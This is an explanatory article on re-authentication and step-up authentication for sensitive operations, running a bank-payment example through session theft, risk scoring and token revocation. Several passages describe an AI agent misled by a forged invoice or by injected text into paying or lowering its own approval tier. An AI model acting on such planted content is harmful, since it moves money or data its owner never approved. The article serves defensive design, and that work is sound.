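# Step-up authentication and re-authentication before sensitive operations

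## What re-authentication and step-up authentication are

Re-authentication means proving identity again during a session that is already logged in. Step-up authentication means requiring stronger or more recent proof of identity than the session already has. A website re-authenticates a logged-in customer when it makes them retype their password before changing an email address. If the customer logged in with a password and the site now also requires a tap on a security key, that is step-up authentication. The two terms overlap in everyday use, and many products do both at once. Both are needed because of how websites keep track of people after login.

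### Sessions and bearer tokens

HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages, has no built-in way to connect one request with the next, so a site must itself link each request to the user who logged in. MDN's *Session management*, part of a reference for web developers, describes the usual design. After the login, the server generates a long random value called the session ID, stores it with a record of the user, and sends a copy to the browser. The browser returns the ID with every later request, normally in a cookie, a small piece of text that the site stores in the browser. The session is the period in which the service accepts requests on this basis without new proof of identity.

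Asking for the password at every click would avoid all this, but people would not tolerate it. *Session Management*, a chapter of the login guidelines from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), favors sessions because people who must continually present credentials find workarounds, such as having software remember the PIN, and then nobody can tell how recent the proof of identity is.

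This convenience carries a risk because an ordinary session cookie is a bearer token, a digital credential that works for whoever holds it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that any party in possession of it can use in every way that any other party in possession can, without proving that it holds a cryptographic key. The definition was written for OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorize one piece of software to act for them at another service without giving it their password. The software receives an access token, which is commonly a bearer token too.

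An hour after a login, a valid cookie shows that somebody passed the login and that the current request comes from a holder of the secret it produced. The service can only assume that they are the same person. NIST does not count cookies as authenticators, the things used to prove identity, such as a security key, a phone or a password. It also bars a relying party, the service that asks for this proof and decides whether to accept it, from treating an access token alone as a sign that the user is present, because the token can remain valid long after the user has left.

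### Asking again, and what it differs from

Bertocci and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Step Up Authentication Challenge Protocol*, standardised how services that use OAuth request a stronger or more recent login. An application sends a request with its access token. If the login behind the token was too weak or too long ago, the service refuses the request and replies with the kinds of login it would accept, the maximum age of the login in seconds, or both. The application sends the user to the login server, which authenticates them to meet those requirements and issues a new token that records how and when they logged in. The application then repeats its original request. Their example is an online shop that requires a stronger login for purchases above a certain price, where only the shop knows the threshold.

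They also warn that "level" and "step up" are metaphors. No universal ranking of login methods exists. A service accepts only certain methods for a certain request, so anyone building such a check has to decide what counts as stronger for that operation.

Authorization, which determines what an account may do, is separate from authentication, which concerns who is using it. The OAuth standards use the error code "insufficient_scope" when a token lacks the necessary privileges and "insufficient_user_authentication" when the login behind the token does not meet the authentication requirements. A clerk without payment rights may not pay an invoice even after re-authenticating with the strongest method available. Before a large transfer, a finance director with full rights in the system may still have to prove their identity.

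An "Are you sure?" box is weaker than either re-authentication or step-up authentication because it requires no authenticator and so adds no evidence about the user's identity. It is useful for catching accidental actions, but a thief or script that controls the session can click "Yes" as easily as the account's owner can.

### What counts as proof

Textbooks sort proofs of identity into three factors: something you know, something you have and something you are. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025), the NIST document that contains the session chapter, lists how each one fails. An attacker can guess a password or watch someone type it. A thief can take a phone or a security key, and malware can copy a key that exists only as software. A fingerprint or face is hard to lose but is not secret, since people leave fingerprints on what they touch and anyone with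 a camera can record a face. The guidelines allow biometrics only together with a physical authenticator. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) requires two different factors, so stealing one is not enough.

The security of re-authentication depends on how the user's proof is sent as well as on which factor is used. A password is the same string every time, so anyone who records it once can send it again. Challenge-response authentication prevents this. The service sends a new random value, called the challenge, and the authenticator signs it with a private key that it does not reveal. The service then checks the signature with the matching public key. A recorded response will not work again because the next challenge is different.

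One-time codes also resist replay, but they can be phished. If someone types a six-digit code into a fake site, the attacker can pass it on to the real site within seconds. Temoshok and colleagues define phishing resistance as the protocol's ability to keep secrets and valid responses from an impostor site without relying on the user's vigilance. No code the user copies by hand meets this definition, because nothing ties it to a particular connection. Passkeys meet it by using a separate key pair for each service. The private key signs a challenge after the user unlocks it, and the browser selects the key by the site's authenticated domain name, so there is no key for a look-alike domain to use.

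The guidelines combine these properties into three assurance levels:

- Level 1 gives basic confidence that the person controls an authenticator belonging to the account, and one factor, such as a password, is enough.
- Level 2 gives high confidence and takes two different factors, and the service must offer at least one phishing-resistant option.
- Level 3 gives very high confidence and takes two factors, one of them a phishing-resistant cryptographic key that nobody can export from its device.

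Step-up authentication raises a session to a higher assurance level. NIST lets a service treat a session as equal to or weaker than the login that opened it, but not as stronger unless the user provides new proof.

### The threats a new check answers

The oldest threat is a passer-by using a device that someone has left logged in and unlocked. OWASP's *Broken Authentication and Session Management*, an archived page from a software security foundation, gives such "walk by" attacks as the reason to re-authenticate before any change to an account. Almost any fresh proof of identity helps, even a password, provided the browser does not fill it in automatically.

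Attackers can steal a session remotely. Markovic (2026), in *Microsoft 365 accounts compromised at 79 organizations, no passwords needed*, reported on a campaign that the security company Huntress tracked from July to September 2026. Some victims signed in through fake pages that relayed the real Microsoft login, including the MFA prompt, and captured the session token. Others entered a code on Microsoft's real page, which approved a login for the attacker. Huntress counted 497 successful sign-ins. In 19 organisations, the attacker deleted the victim's MFA methods and registered a new one within three hours, which gave the attacker lasting access. Microsoft has also seen attackers change passwords and MFA settings for this purpose after luring people to fake login pages through search results and advertisements.

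In one incident in the Huntress case, the hijacked session appeared 12 minutes after the victim reached the MFA prompt, and in another it appeared after four minutes. A rule that only checked whether the login was less than 15 minutes old would have allowed both sessions, because the recent logins were real and belonged to the victims. The rule must require new proof at the moment of the operation, in a form that a relay page cannot pass along.

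Malware can also steal a login session without a fake page. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) describes programs that copied saved passwords and login cookies from people's computers, including cookies for sessions with Anthropic's AI service Claude. Two-factor login did not help because the cookies were created after login. Anthropic signed the affected users out, which ended the stolen sessions, and told them to remove the malware still on their computers before doing anything else.

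Browser makers now have a partial defense against copied cookies. Google's Chrome can tie a session to one computer, as Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger (2026) explain in *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials*. A security chip holds a private key that cannot leave the machine, and the server issues fresh short-lived cookies only while the browser proves that it has the key, so a copied cookie soon expires. According to Google's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026), the feature has been on by default since May 2026 for business users of Google Workspace who run Chrome on Windows. However, the binding starts at login, so it offers little protection against a relay page that carried out the login itself.

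It also does not stop malware that stays on the victim's machine and works inside the live session. A site can hide its cookie from scripts on the page, but according to MDN, hostile code can still send requests from the user's browser, which attaches the cookie. To the server, these requests look like the user's own. A useful check therefore has to require something the malware cannot operate. Temoshok and colleagues call this property authentication intent, meaning that the person must respond explicitly to each authentication request, for instance by pressing a button on a hardware key. They claim only that this makes silent misuse harder, which is probably right, since malware can still wait for the user to press the button for another reason.

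The last threat comes from software that people deliberately authorize to act for them, through an access token or by letting it control a browser where they are logged in. The program has valid credentials and its owner's general consent, but it may still misread an instruction, follow a forged document, or do something its owner would have refused if asked. The relying party has no impostor to detect, but it lacks evidence that the owner wants this particular operation carried out.

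### One payment and four questions

The running example is an invented case. A finance officer processes supplier invoices with an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to carry out multi-step tasks. At 9 a.m. the officer logs in to the company's bank and gives the agent access to the session. At 10 a.m. the agent submits a €4,800 payment to a supplier the company has never paid before.

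The invoice may be perfectly good. But the bank would receive the same request from a colleague at the officer's unlocked computer, from a thief with a copied cookie, from malware in the browser, or from an agent that had taken a forged invoice for a real one. The session is valid in each case, and the account has the right to pay. Before it releases the money, the bank needs answers to four questions:

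- Who approved?
- Were they present?
- How recently?
- Which exact action did they approve?

Suppose the bank responds with an ordinary password prompt, and the correct password comes back.

The bank learns only that whoever or whatever approved had the password. That could be the officer, anyone who has phished the officer, or quite possibly the thief with the cookie, because infostealers take saved passwords along with cookies. If the browser fills in passwords automatically, it could also be the agent.

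The bank has learned almost nothing about whether anyone is present, because software can submit a stored password on its own. Evidence of presence requires an authenticator that a person has to operate, and a touch proves less than a PIN or fingerprint.

The bank knows to the second when the password arrived, but not when the officer last typed it, because a password recorded last month looks identical to one typed just now. The time limit on a check also matters, because if the bank treats the whole session as freshly checked, a second payment ten minutes later goes through without a new prompt.

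The password contains no information about the payment's amount or payee. The same password would release €4,800 to the new supplier or €48,000 to a stranger, and the bank's log would show only that a correct password came in shortly before a payment went out. A better authenticator does not fix this by itself. If the officer's security key signs only a random challenge, the bank has good evidence that the officer just touched the key, but no evidence of what the officer thought they were approving. That evidence requires an approval that is valid only for the amount and payee the officer saw, which is called dynamic linking.

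## Deciding which operations need a new check

Demanding new proof before every request would make the agent in the bank example pointless, but the bank cannot rely on the morning's login either. It has to choose which operations need a new check, starting with a full inventory of operations. The server's own list of pages and API methods (the commands that programs can send it) is a better source than the menus users see, which may leave out bulk uploads, support tools and old API versions that still work.

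### Sorting the inventory

Four properties matter: reversibility, value, exposure of data, and whether the operation would let an intruder keep access.

Reversibility depends on who would have to undo the operation and how soon they would notice. A user can restore a deleted draft without hurry, but an instant transfer leaves the bank within seconds. Value means the most a request could cost, so a payment method that usually handles €200 invoices but accepts €200,000 should be treated as a large payment. Exposure covers operations that reveal data without changing it. Exporting a customer list can be harder to undo than a write, because nobody can take the information back once a thief has it. An operation gives an intruder lasting access if it lets them get back in after the owner has logged out or changed the password.

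One serious answer is enough to put an operation on the list. Averaging the four would rank a change of email address near the bottom, because it moves no money and reveals nothing at the time. For the officer's company, the sorting might look like this:

| Operation | Can the owner undo it? | Money at stake | Data exposed | Keeps an intruder in? | New check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read one invoice | Nothing to undo | None | Little | No | No |
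| Mark an invoice as disputed | Yes | None | None | No | No |
| Export all suppliers' bank details | No | None directly | A great deal | No | Yes |
| Change a supplier's account number | Until the next payment | Every later payment | None | No | Yes |
| Pay €4,800 to a new supplier | Rarely | €4,800 | None | No | Yes |
| Change the login email address | Not once locked out | None directly | Later messages | Yes | Yes |
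| Create an access token | Yes, if anyone notices | Whatever the token allows | Whatever the token allows | Yes | Yes |

### Changes to the account itself

Many services send password reset links to the account's email address. If an intruder in a live session can change that address without a new check, they can request a reset, open the link in their own mailbox and choose a new password. This bypasses any requirement to enter the current password on the site's password change form.

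An intruder can also use other account settings to take or keep control of an account. Changing the password locks the owner out. A passkey that the intruder registers can keep working after the owner changes the password, and a recovery phone number can let the intruder back in after the owner removes the passkey. OWASP's *Authentication Cheat Sheet* tells developers to ask for current credentials before a user changes a password or email address, and before a purchase is shipped to a new address, where the loss is immediate.

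Most large sites follow this advice for passwords. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update*, Krause, Suray and colleagues (2025) opened accounts on 111 top-ranked websites between September 2024 and February 2025 and tried to change each password. They found a form for logged-in users on 96 sites, and 80 of those forms (83%) asked for the current password. Eleven sites made users verify their identity before reaching the form. These 11 may overlap with the 80, so between 5 and 16 sites seem to have required only a logged-in session.

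The same study found weaker protections after a password change. Only 8 of the 96 sites ended every session and 12 ended some, so an owner who changes the password to evict an intruder may leave the intruder logged in. Thirty-four sites sent no notice of the change, though a notice would be a poor substitute for a check because the owner reads it after the event. *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure*, by Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, surveyed the security notifications and logs of 100 popular services and found the three faults named in its title.

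Sites have guarded the second factor less carefully. Ghorbani Lyastani, Backes and Bugiel (2022), in *A Systematic Study of the Consistency of Two-Factor Authentication User Journeys*, recorded how 85 popular sites handled two-factor login in the summer of 2021. They write that most sites verified the user's identity before a change to two-factor settings, but the majority was only about 55%, judging by their score of 0.99 for how evenly sites split on this feature (1.00 is a perfectly even split). Only about half checked before letting a user switch two-factor login off.

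Those figures are five years old, and practice may have improved. Still, it is odd to protect the password better than the setting that limits the damage if the password is stolen.

### What published lists cover

GitHub, a service that hosts software projects, calls its check "sudo mode". An earlier version of GitHub's *Sudo mode* page gave four examples of operations that need the check: changing an email address, authorizing an outside application, adding a login key, and creating an access token or application. According to the page, they need it because each could let a new person or system into the account.

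GitHub now lists eight groups of actions that require a new check, including invitations to an organization and changes to its security settings. The list also covers webhooks, which send data about a project to an outside address whenever something happens in it. Some actions that only display information require the check too, such as viewing a webhook or a set of recovery codes.

However, in companies that manage their employees' GitHub accounts centrally, only the account that set up the system gets these prompts, because GitHub stores no credentials for the others. A newer feature, Proof of Presence, can send people to their company's login service before a protected action. It is in public preview and so far supports only Microsoft Entra ID.

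Other products require a new check for whole areas. GLPI's *Re-authentication (“sudo mode”)*, the documentation of an IT management program, describes a check before the program displays its pages on users, access rights, plugins or logs. This is simpler to maintain than a list of single actions, but it also prompts administrators who only want to view the pages.

A list of sensitive operations also has no effect unless the check is enabled. Redmine's *Sudo mode* added a similar check to a project management program as an option. Maeda later pointed out in *Enable sudo mode by default* that the option was off by default and missing from the administration screens, so administrators would probably find it only by reading an example configuration file. Redmine's developers have since closed the request as fixed.

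OWASP's Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS) 5.0, a set of requirements for testing web applications, covers re-authentication under "Defenses Against Session Abuse". It requires full re-authentication before changes to anything that affects login or recovery, such as the email address, phone number or MFA configuration, but requires a further check for "highly sensitive" transactions only at the highest of its three levels. arc42's *OWASP Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS)*, a summary of the standard, lists finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure as the settings for that level. The account changes are much the same everywhere, so ASVS can list them, but which transactions are highly sensitive depends on the business.

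European payment law works in the other direction, from a broad rule to exemptions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out when banks and other payment providers must apply strong customer authentication, the law's term for MFA. The rule covers opening a payment account online, starting an electronic payment, and any other remote action that carries a risk of payment fraud. Providers may then skip the check in certain cases, among them:

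- looking at balances and the last 90 days of payments, except on the first visit or when more than 180 days have passed since the last check;
- paying someone on the customer's list of trusted payees;
- repeating a payment of the same amount to the same payee;
- moving money between the customer's own accounts at one provider;
- making small payments, within limits on their sum or number.

The Commission closed a loophole in two of these exemptions by requiring strong authentication to create or amend the list of trusted payees and to make the first payment in a repeating series. Without the first requirement, the officer's agent could add the new supplier to the list and then pay €4,800 without a prompt. Other exemptions cover payments that look low-risk in context and dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators consider equally secure, so a company's bank may have more freedom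 than a consumer's.

The AWS guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* bases the approval an AI agent needs on the type of action. Reads need no approval, and low-risk changes need one reviewer. Payments, data deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval, which may mean several reviewers or approval through a separate channel.

AWS adds that fixed rules must determine an operation's final tier, because a language model that reads the same untrusted content as the agent could be manipulated into choosing a lower one. In the officer's case, text in a forged invoice could otherwise determine whether anyone checks the invoice. The advice on reads is too lenient, because exporting suppliers' bank details, as in the table above, and viewing recovery codes at GitHub are both reads. A builder who adopts these tiers still has to add authentication, because a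 reviewer's approval is only as reliable as the proof that the reviewer gave it.

### Counting the prompts

Suppose the officer's agent makes 200 calls to the bank and the accounting system in an eight-hour day. Of these, 180 are reads, 16 are changes that someone can reverse, and 4 are payments, one of them to a new payee. If every prompt covers a single call, three policies give very different days:

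| Policy | Prompts for reads | Prompts for reversible changes | Prompts for payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check every call | 180 | 16 | 4 | 200 |
| Check every change and payment | 0 | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Check only payments to new payees | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Under the strictest policy, the officer gets a prompt every 2.4 minutes on average, and few people would still read the prompts by lunchtime. Checking every change and payment, which is roughly the AWS baseline, means a prompt every 24 minutes. The last policy resembles the European exemption for trusted payees and prompts the officer only once, for the payment most likely to be a mistake or a fraud.

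That single prompt is enough only if the changes were sorted correctly. Suppose one of the 16 "reversible" changes replaces the account number of a supplier the company has paid for years. The next payment to that supplier goes to whoever owns the new account, and the officer sees no prompt because the supplier's name is not new. The bank should identify payees by account number and treat an edited number as a new payee.

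### Limits that add up

A rule that requires a new check for payments over €1,000 would catch a €4,800 invoice paid all at once, but not one split into five payments of €960. Such a split is not necessarily malicious, since some suppliers bill in instalments.

The server therefore has to keep a running total of the money that has left without a check. With a cumulative limit of €1,000, the first €960 payment passes, and the second triggers a prompt because it would bring the total to €1,920. If each approval resets the total to zero, the third payment passes, the fourth triggers a prompt and the fifth passes, so the officer sees two prompts and €2,880 leaves unchecked. If the total runs all day regardless of approvals, the officer sees four prompts and only €960 leaves unchecked.

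Under European law, a provider may skip strong authentication for an online payment of up to €30 if the earlier payments since the last strong authentication total no more than €100 or number no more than five. For contactless payments in shops, the limits are €50, €150 and five.

The wording for online payments counts only earlier payments towards the limit. A customer who has already spent €100 can therefore spend another €30 without a check, for a total of €130. A provider that counts the number of payments instead can allow a sixth after five earlier ones, for a total of up to €180. These amounts are tolerable for a consumer, but with a €1,000 limit, the same wording would allow two payments of €960 before the first check. A company should therefore include the current payment in the total.

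The counter's effect also depends on whose payments it adds together. In *Application of the Low Value Transaction Limits*, the European Banking Authority answered a bank's question about family accounts that several people use. It said that the limits apply to the account holder, with no separate allowance for each authorized person, but that each payment instrument has its own count. A second card therefore doubles the amount that can leave the account without a check. A company whose agent can pay by card and by bank transfer would do better to keep one total across both.

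The bank should also combine a cumulative limit with the rule on new payees. If the officer approves a first payment of €960 and the bank then treats the supplier as trusted, it will not check the payee for the remaining four payments. The bank should ask the officer separately whether to trust the supplier for future payments.

### Enforcing the check on every route

Hiding the "Pay" button until the officer touches a security key does not stop software from sending the payment request straight to the server, as an agent that uses an API normally does. The server itself must refuse the request until the officer has touched the key.

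Silverstripe's *Sudo mode*, part of the documentation for a website management system, describes a design that separates enforcement from the user interface. Before handling a sensitive request, the server looks up whether the session has passed a recent check. If it has not, the server returns an error and stops. A separate component handles sudo mode in the administration screens. Without that component, the screens would be harder to use, but the server would still refuse sensitive requests from sessions without a recent check.

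The safest place for the check is the function that carries out the operation, because the website, mobile app, API and bulk upload can all share it. Developers who put the check on each page will eventually forget one. Unattended programs need a separate decision, since nobody is there to answer a prompt. The last convenient time to check a person is when they create the program's access token, and GitHub requires re-authentication for this step. The token should have as few permissions as possible.

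A team can test the enforcement on its own system with test accounts:

1. Log in, let any earlier check expire, and send the request directly to the server. Look in the database as well as at the reply, because faulty code can return an error after it has made the change.
2. Repeat this through every route in the inventory, including access tokens, file uploads, scheduled jobs and old API versions.
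3. Pass the check in one session and send the request from another. The server should refuse it.
4. Try the indirect routes, such as changing the email address and then resetting the password, or adding a trusted payee and then paying it.
5. Send several payments at the same moment, each below the limit. If two requests read the counter before either updates it, both will pass, so the server has to check the total and reserve the amount in one step.

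The inventory goes out of date whenever a developer adds a feature. An automated test can block the release of any operation that nobody has classified yet, and the server can apply its strictest check to that operation until someone classifies it.

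## Asking for more when the circumstances look unusual

A fixed list of sensitive operations treats every request for the same operation alike. The bank would prompt for the first payment to a new supplier whether the request came from the officer's office at 10 a.m. or from another continent at 3 a.m., and it would let either session read invoices without a prompt. With risk-based authentication, the service also requires more proof when a login or request looks unusual for that user.

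At each login, the service records features such as the network address, browser, location and time. It compares them with the account's past logins and calculates a risk score. A low score lets the user in without further checks. A medium score leads to a challenge, which is a request for extra proof such as a code or a tap on a phone. A very high score can block the login.

Services seldom publish their methods, so *Is This Really You?* (Wiefling, Lo Iacono and Dürmuth, 2020) tested eight popular services from the outside to work out which features they used.

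### Calculating the score

The best-documented formula comes from a study of LinkedIn, the professional network. Freeman, Jain and colleagues (2016), in *Who Are You?*, assume that the password was correct and compare two explanations for the login, an attacker and the account's owner:

score = ∏ₖ [ p(A | xₖ) · p(xₖ) / p(xₖ | u, L) ] · p(u | A) / p(u | L)

Here u is the user, A is an attack, L is a legitimate login, and each xₖ is the value of one feature, such as a particular network. The symbol ∏ₖ means the product of the bracketed terms for all the features.

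- p(xₖ) is the share of all logins to the service that have this value.
- p(xₖ | u, L) is the share of this user's own legitimate logins that have it.
- p(A | xₖ) is the probability that a login with this value is an attack, which a service can estimate from records of abusive networks and programs.
- p(u | A) is the probability that an attack, when one happens, targets this user.
- p(u | L) is this user's share of all legitimate logins.

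Suppose the bank has no data on attacks, so it leaves out p(A | xₖ) and treats the last fraction as 1. With invented shares, two logins by the officer compare like this:

| Login | Network | Browser | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual network, usual browser | 2% / 80% = 0.025 | 10% / 90% = 0.11 | about 0.003 |
| New network, usual browser | 1% / 0.1% = 10 | 10% / 90% = 0.11 | about 1.1 |

The new network makes the score 400 times higher. The usual network is strong evidence that the user is the officer because few other customers use it. A network that was as common in the officer's history as in everyone else's would give a ratio of 1 and provide no evidence either way.

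The officer has never used the new network, so its share of the officer's history is zero, and the formula cannot divide by zero. Freeman and colleagues therefore use smoothing, which reserves some probability for unseen values. If a user has logged in nine times from nine addresses and the service assumes there are three more it has not seen, a new address gets a probability of 1/12. They also group addresses by internet provider and country, so that a new address at the user's usual provider is less surprising than one in a new country.

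The first guess at the number of unseen addresses was too low. In a small example, it made a login from a new country only twice as surprising as one from the most familiar provider. A developer could easily overlook this setting, but assuming as many unseen addresses as seen ones raised the share of attacks caught from 43% to 88% at the same rate of false alarms.

The last fraction in the formula gives higher scores to people who seldom log in. Take a service with 1,000 users, all equally likely targets, and 10,000 past logins. A user with 40 of those logins gets 0.001 / 0.004 = 0.25, while a user with two gets 0.001 / 0.0002 = 5. The occasional user's score is 20 times as high before the service considers any features.

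Two simplifications keep the formula workable. It treats features as independent, which is not quite true, since phone browsers mostly appear on phone networks. It also assumes that attackers do not choose their network and browser to match the victim's, though some do.

### Choosing a threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more real users. Freeman and colleagues built their model from six months of LinkedIn logins and tested it on the next six, using about 300,000 legitimate logins, one attack by a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and a set of accounts that LinkedIn's security team had confirmed as compromised. A simple rule that flagged any login from a new country would have caught 99% of the botnet's attempts but only 7% of the compromises, while flagging 4% of legitimate logins. With a threshold that flagged 10% of legitimate logins, the model caught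 95% of the botnet's attempts and 77% of the compromises. The comparison puts the simple rule at a disadvantage, because these compromises had already got past LinkedIn's existing defenses, which checked the country.

When attacks are rare, challenging 10% of legitimate logins means challenging far more real users than attackers. If 100 of a service's 100,000 logins are attacks, that threshold would catch about 77 of them and challenge 9,990 legitimate logins, or about 130 for every attack caught.

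Whether that is worthwhile depends on what each mistake costs. *Towards a Risk-Cost Model for Financial Adaptive Authentication* (Khadka and Das, 2026) proposes choosing the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose letting a thief through costs the bank €4,800 and turning the officer away costs €20. If the bank can only accept or reject a request, it should accept while the odds of an impostor are below 20 to 4,800, or 1 to 240. Now add a challenge that costs €0.50 in time and annoyance and gives the right result 95% of the time. By the paper's formulas, the bank should accept the request while the probability of an impostor is below about 0.03%, challenge it up to about 7%, and reject it above that.

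The model is theoretical, and Khadka and Das did not test it on data. It needs a true probability, so the LinkedIn score would have to be calibrated against past cases before the model could use it. The model also uses the same success rate for challenges to owners and to impostors, although the two rates can differ greatly.

A bank with good logs can set its threshold without knowing every cost:

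1. Collect several months of logins and remove the known attacks.
2. Replay the rest in order, scoring each login only against the history that existed at that moment.
3. Score a set of attacks in which the password is correct, using past takeovers and simulated logins from other networks and devices.
4. Find the threshold that stops the desired share of attacks, and count the challenges that real users would have received. Count daily and occasional users separately.

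### Evidence from large services

Wiefling, Jørgensen and colleagues (2022), in *Pump Up Password Security!*, followed much the same procedure at Telenor, a Norwegian telecommunications company. They had 31.3 million login attempts by 3.3 million users over a year, 12.5 million of them successful, and scored them with a version of the LinkedIn formula. All their simulated attackers knew the password. The "naive" attacker used a random address somewhere in the world, the "VPN" attacker used one in the victim's country, and the "targeted" attacker also chose a likely address, device and browser. The table gives the median number of logins per challenge for users with 12 logins in their history:

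| Attacks stopped | Naive attacker | VPN attacker | Targeted attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 99.5% | 4 | 3 | 2.4 |
| 99% | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 98% | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 90% | No challenge | 12 | 12 |

Blocking a targeted attacker 99.9% of the time rather than 99% means challenging a user at two in three logins instead of one in four. Most of the attacks the researchers identified did not call for such a strict setting, since 97% came from outside the victim's country.

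The averages don't show how much the challenge rate varies between users. At a setting that stopped 99% of VPN and targeted attacks, the typical daily user was challenged at every fourth login, but people who logged in weekly or less were challenged almost every time. Wiefling and colleagues suggest accepting a somewhat lower block rate on services that people rarely use. They also tried a threshold that starts high and falls as a user's history grows, because legitimate users' scores fall too. This reduced challenges with similar protection.

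A simpler model that only looked for exact matches in the user's history was more fragile. It stopped 96% of VPN attackers, but a tiny change in its threshold cut that to 53%. *What's in Score for Website Users* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2021), an earlier study of a site with 780 users, also found that small configuration changes had large effects, so copying another company's threshold is unwise.

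The largest study of what happens after a login is scored for risk is now mainly of historical interest, because its data are from 2017 and 2018. *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) matched Google's login records with over 350,000 known hijacking attempts. Google's risk analysis and challenges together stopped more than 99.99% of automated attempts and 92% of attacks that began with phishing. Among the challenges, a phone prompt stopped 99% of phishers, but a question about the last login location stopped 10%.

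The same researchers sampled 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users. About half of these users failed the challenge, though 97% got into their accounts within a short time. In one experiment, Google challenged random people on familiar devices, and only 35% passed a phone prompt. That figure probably understates how many would pass in normal use, because people could skip the challenge after five seconds and still get in. But some could not have passed, since Google (2019) reported that 38% of users in an experiment did not have their phone at hand when challenged.

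People seem to accept risk-based checks. *More Than Just Good Passwords?* (Wiefling, Dürmuth and Lo Iacono, 2020) reports a laboratory study in which 65 participants considered these checks more usable than comparable two-factor logins and safer than a password alone. They preferred two-factor login only for sites with high security demands, presumably including banks. The study also found that emailed codes can lead to a second challenge, because the email provider may run its own risk check.

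Recent research leans towards machine learning, which *A Systematic Review of Context- and Behavior-Aware Adaptive Authentication in Mobile Environments* (2025) found in 64.3% of the papers it covered. At Telenor, however, general-purpose methods for detecting outliers did poorly. The average user had only about four logins to learn from, and browser names have no natural order for measuring how far apart they are. *Detecting Security Threats from Logon Data* (2026) instead compares many attributes with the account's own baseline, so that small deviations can stand out in combination. Its example of an attacker who stays below every individual alarm threshold is an illustration, not a measured result.

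### Imitators, travellers and thin histories

Attackers can evade risk checks by imitating the victim's usual browser and location. Freeman and colleagues simulated an attacker who had the victim's exact browser identification and an IP address in the same country. Their model caught 74% of these logins while flagging 10% of legitimate ones. Without data on the reputation of networks and browsers, it caught only 19%. Milka, a Google engineer, has described evidence that attackers now collect the data used in risk profiles along with the answers to challenges.

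Reputation data can also make detection worse. When Wiefling and colleagues added feature data from failed logins, their model got worse at telling attackers from users. The attackers had probably picked popular browsers, so ordinary people with those browsers received high scores. LinkedIn had an internal reputation system, while the Telenor study only counted failed logins, which helps explain why their results differ. A bank should test such data on its own logs before using it.

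Some features are harder to fake than others. An attacker can easily copy a browser's identification, but getting a network address near the victim takes some effort. The delay before a device answers the server is even harder to fake, because a distant device cannot answer as fast as a nearby one. Checking these features doesn't help against malware on the officer's own computer, because that computer has the right network, browser and delay.

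A short login history reduces convenience more than security. At LinkedIn, the model caught 75% of compromises among members with fewer than eight past logins and 77% among the rest. At Telenor, eight stored logins were enough to stop 99.5% of targeted attacks while challenging users on fewer than half of logins. The same can't be assumed for accounts with no history, which the LinkedIn study left out.

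Travel, new devices, reassigned network addresses and local customs all make honest users look suspicious. Wiefling and colleagues mention rural Myanmar, where shop staff set up online accounts for customers, so many unrelated accounts are created over the same connection.

Sometimes the user cannot answer a stronger challenge. *Adaptive Authorization as a Second Line of Defense* (Alnour, Nuseibeh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who logs in from an ambulance over unsecured Wi-Fi. The paper's system lets the doctor see the patient's profile and order tests, but turns off less important functions such as printing reports. In six modelled scenarios from healthcare and industrial control, the system reduced risk while keeping every essential operation available. The bank could do something similar by letting a user whose session looks unusual read invoices and draft payments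 but not release them. This would also restrict the real officer, since the bank cannot tell which sessions are legitimate.

All of this requires a record of where, when and on what device people log in. Telenor gave the researchers scrambled network addresses, which does not affect the score because the formula only checks whether two addresses match. Deleting old records can weaken protection against targeted attackers. Three months of history was enough against naive attackers, but the researchers recommend at least six months for daily users if the service wants to stop targeted ones. They also replaced the address with the response delay and got nearly the same results, though only for mobile logins.

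### Reassessing a session after login

A risk score calculated at 9 a.m. cannot reflect a password leak discovered at 10 a.m. Access tokens make this worse because a service may keep accepting one until it expires. Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation* reports that the company tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they made its services less pleasant to use and less reliable without removing the risk.

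Continuous Access Evaluation (CAE) links Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, with the relying parties that accept its tokens. A relying party can report that a user's network has changed, and Entra ID can tell it to stop accepting that user's tokens. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID* (2026) dates the general release to January 2022. In an example from Microsoft, leaked credentials make a user high risk while their token has 75 minutes left, and CAE cuts off the application's access before the token expires. Microsoft lists password resets, revocation by an administrator and changes of location among the events that prompt a reassessment in Azure DevOps, a service for software teams.

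Because CAE can revoke tokens early, Microsoft lets them last up to 28 hours instead of the usual 60 to 90 minutes. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Entra ID Continuous Access Evaluation and Microsoft 365* (2026) cautions that longer lifetimes are not necessarily good. If nobody notices a theft, no event triggers revocation, and the thief keeps the token for longer. Even when an event triggers revocation, it can take up to 15 minutes, which is fast enough to limit the theft of a mailbox but too slow to stop an instant payment.

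The officer's employer and bank would need a common format to exchange such warnings. The OpenID Foundation (2025), a standards body, has approved three specifications for this purpose. The Shared Signals Framework delivers security events between systems, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) describes changes to sessions, and RISC covers changes to account security. If the employer reset the officer's password after a suspected theft, it could send the bank an event, and the bank could demand a new login before accepting another payment.

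Products from different makers still have to implement the standards compatibly. A profile meant to ensure this for CAEP was not final in September 2026, when the working group decided to make corrections and restart the review, according to the OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

### When an agent's traffic looks like an attack

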